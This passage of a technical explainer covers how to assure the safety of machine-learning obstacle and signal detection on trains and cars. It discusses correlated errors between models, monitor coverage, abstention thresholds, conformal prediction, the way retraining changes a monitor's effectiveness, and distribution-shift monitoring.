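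The same reasoning applies to hardware. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood shows that redundant components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent when their failure probabilities vary with the operating environment, and that using deliberately different components can avoid this.

According to the theory, the train would benefit more from different sensors than from different software. A neural network and a conventional program may process an image very differently, but both have trouble in the dark if the image comes from an ordinary camera. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to reduce the hazard rate further. Their calculation does not depend on these sensors, because it already assumes that the camera channels are independent.

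### Measured errors of neural networks

Recent measurements of shared errors come mainly from language models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the probability that two models both err in terms of their error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Even a small correlation matters if errors are rare. For two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles, a correlation of 0.04 nearly doubles the probability that both miss, from 0.16% to 0.31%.

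Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge whether statements were true. They used both the models' written answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the train's two channels had a correlation of 0.26, they would both miss 1.2% of obstacles, about seven times as many as if their errors were independent. Judging written statements is very different from detecting obstacles, though, so the true correlation for the train could be higher or lower.

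Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The rate of joint errors depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors, so a more accurate second model can be a better choice than a less similar one.

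Contradictory answers can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error, whichever statement is true. Counting such contradictions gives a lower bound on shared errors, but a safety calculation needs an upper bound.

Other studies also found strong dependence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

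At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A law student cannot use this without knowing which model is right, but a train can, because its voter treats an obstacle as present whenever any channel reports one. But all 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, they would all have failed on only 0.003%, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

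*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same company or are more accurate. Higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily make errors more independent. But this measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, which is what matters for detectors that can only report an obstacle or not.

There is less evidence about images. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the errors of all the models it compared on tabular data were positively correlated. Correlated errors were more widespread among language models than among image classifiers. This is mildly encouraging for camera systems, but engineers still have to measure how often their own channels miss together.

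### Monitors and their coverage

A monitor's coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that it catches in time. If a classifier misses obstacles with probability p and the monitor has coverage c, the remaining miss probability is

p × (1 − c)

If a classifier misses 4%, the monitor can overlook at most about one in 52,000 of those misses to keep the train within the classifier's limit of 7.7 in 10 million.

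*Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, 2022) examines the gap between safety objectives and machine learning performance in one railway application, recognizing light signals beside the track, and one application in cars. The researchers found that performance fell far short of the objectives in both cases, then assessed several ways to reduce the error rate: combining different models, monitoring, letting the classifier decline to answer, conformal prediction, and combining successive images.

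One objection to monitors is that a good one may have to be as complex as the classifier it checks. To recognise every missed obstacle, a monitor would have to detect obstacles better than the classifier, and its failure probability would be just as hard to estimate.

A monitor can be simple if its task is easier than the classifier's. It might check whether the image is too dark, or whether lidar detects anything solid between the rails, but it will then catch only some kinds of miss. Monitors are also easier to build for some claims than for others. When a classifier reports a green signal, it can pass on the lamp's position so that a short program can check whether the pixels there are green, but there is no single place to check when it reports a clear track.

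### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain when it is unsure, and the train can then slow down or alert a remote operator. Developers usually set two thresholds instead of one. For example, a score below 0.3 might mean "clear", a score above 0.7 "obstacle", and anything in between "unsure". In an invented test with 1,000 obstacle images, the detector labels 70 of them "unsure" and 10 "clear". With a single threshold of 0.5, it would have missed 40.

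Abstention therefore reduces the misses from 4% to 1%. If the detector also abstains on 450 of 9,000 clear images, the train slows down for 5% of them. Developers can catch more misses by widening the range of scores that trigger abstention, but this causes more delays. They cannot catch misses with very low scores this way unless the detector abstains on nearly every image. A network trained without images of fallen trees may give a very low score to an image of a tree lying across the track.

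Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold so that the miss probability has a guaranteed limit. Developers collect 999 new obstacle images, rank them by score and use the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. A new obstacle's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 places before, between or after the ranked scores. The detector misses the obstacle only if its score falls into one of the lowest ten places, so the miss probability is

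10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

The guarantee holds for any network, but a poor one needs a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms. If developers set a threshold for clear images in the same way, some scores will be compatible with both answers. The classifier then reports both, which amounts to "unsure".

Like other test results, the guarantee holds only for obstacles from the same distribution as the 999 images. A strict limit also requires many more images. Even if developers use the lowest score as the threshold, they need about 1.3 million obstacle images to guarantee the train's limit of 7.7 misses in 10 million. This is fewer than the 3.9 million required by the rule of three because the conformal guarantee is only an average over all the sets of images that developers might have collected, and does not give 95% confidence in the particular threshold they chose.

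Applying the method to a whole vision system is harder. To read a railway signal, a system must first find it in the image and then determine what it shows. In *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, Andéol and Masséna (2025) note that conformal methods for object detection often cover only one of these tasks, usually finding the object. They apply a more comprehensive framework to railway signals. Separate guarantees also become weaker when combined. If each step fails at most 1% of the time, the whole system may fail up to 2% of the time.

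### A better controller with a less useful monitor

A monitor's coverage, c, depends on which misses the classifier makes, so it can change each time engineers retrain the classifier. Multiplying the new miss rate by the old value of 1 − c may therefore give the wrong rate of uncaught misses.

For example, a classifier might miss 40 of 1,000 obstacles. A lidar monitor detects 36 of these, mostly vehicles in poor light, but misses 4 low objects, so its coverage is 90%. Retraining then eliminates 30 of the vehicle misses. The classifier now misses only 10 obstacles, and the monitor detects 6 of them, so its coverage has fallen to 60%. Both still miss the 4 low objects, whereas engineers who assumed 90% coverage would expect them both to miss only one obstacle.

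Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive a car and saved five versions, C1 to C5, at successive stages. A conventional program monitored the road with lidar and could trigger emergency braking. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios with different routes and amounts of traffic. Whenever the car crashed, they replayed the last two seconds with the monitor switched on to see whether it would have prevented the crash.

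The table compares the two safest versions at two of the four traffic levels:

| | C2, normal traffic | C5, normal traffic | C2, twice as many vehicles | C5, twice as many vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Monitor's coverage | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, C5 is clearly the better driver, but with it, C5 crashes more often than C2 at all four traffic levels. In normal traffic the difference is very small, and Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashes 18% more often than C2. Averaged over all traffic levels, an engineer who used the coverage measured with C2 would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

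These cars were extremely unsafe, crashing every few kilometres even with the monitor, and the replay left out crashes that the monitor itself might cause by braking without reason. The experiment therefore does not show how common the effect is in real vehicles, as Terrosi and colleagues emphasise. But it shows that engineers cannot rule the effect out, so they have to test the classifier and monitor together after every retraining. This removes much of the convenience of assessing a simple monitor once.

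### Detecting changed conditions

Some monitors check whether the inputs still resemble the training data, not whether individual answers are correct. Cima and colleagues call a match between the two a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data. These monitors need no labels, so engineers can detect a change before anyone has counted additional misses. But changed inputs do not always lead to more errors. For example, snow beside the track alters every image but may leave the miss rate unchanged.

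*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a monitor of this kind to a Bayesian network. Its simulated example is a platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles following a human-driven one. A neural network reads speed limit signs, and a method called SafeML compares each image with the training images of the sign the network predicted.

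SafeML measures how far the pixel values in each image are from those in the training images, separately for red, green and blue. It then takes repeated random samples to estimate how likely a distance this large would be by chance. If the probability is 1% or less for any of the three colours, it flags the image as unreliable. (In one place, the paper says that all three colours must deviate, but its formula requires only one.)

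The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It calculates the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When speed and distance are normal, the flag raises the probability of a critical failure from 4% to 54%, and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

The example shows how a safety model can replace a fixed failure probability with one that changes during the journey. The numbers are not yet useful for a hazard rate. The researchers say that SafeML should supply the probability that the network is wrong, but in the experiment it supplies only a yes or no. The 54% therefore depends on probabilities built into the Bayesian network, which the paper does not derive from measured error rates.

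The tests were also small and concentrated on signs that the network had misread. The main table in Arshadizadeh and colleagues' paper has ten cases. SafeML flagged eight, including two that the network had read correctly. The paper's text describes one of the two unflagged cases as a misreading, but the table lists it as correct. These results do not show how often the monitor would flag correctly read signs in ordinary driving, or how many misreadings it would miss.

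With those two figures, engineers could calculate the probability they need. Suppose that the network misreads 2% of signs, and that the monitor flags 90% of the misread signs and 10% of the others. After a flag, the probability that the sign is misread is

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

Without a flag, it is about 0.2%.

Comparing overall pixel values would be riskier for the train than for road signs. A sign fills most of its cropped picture, but a distant lorry covers only a small part of a railway image, so a sunset changes the overall pixel values far more than the lorry does. The monitor could therefore stop the train for a sunset and accept an image with an unfamiliar obstacle that the classifier has missed.
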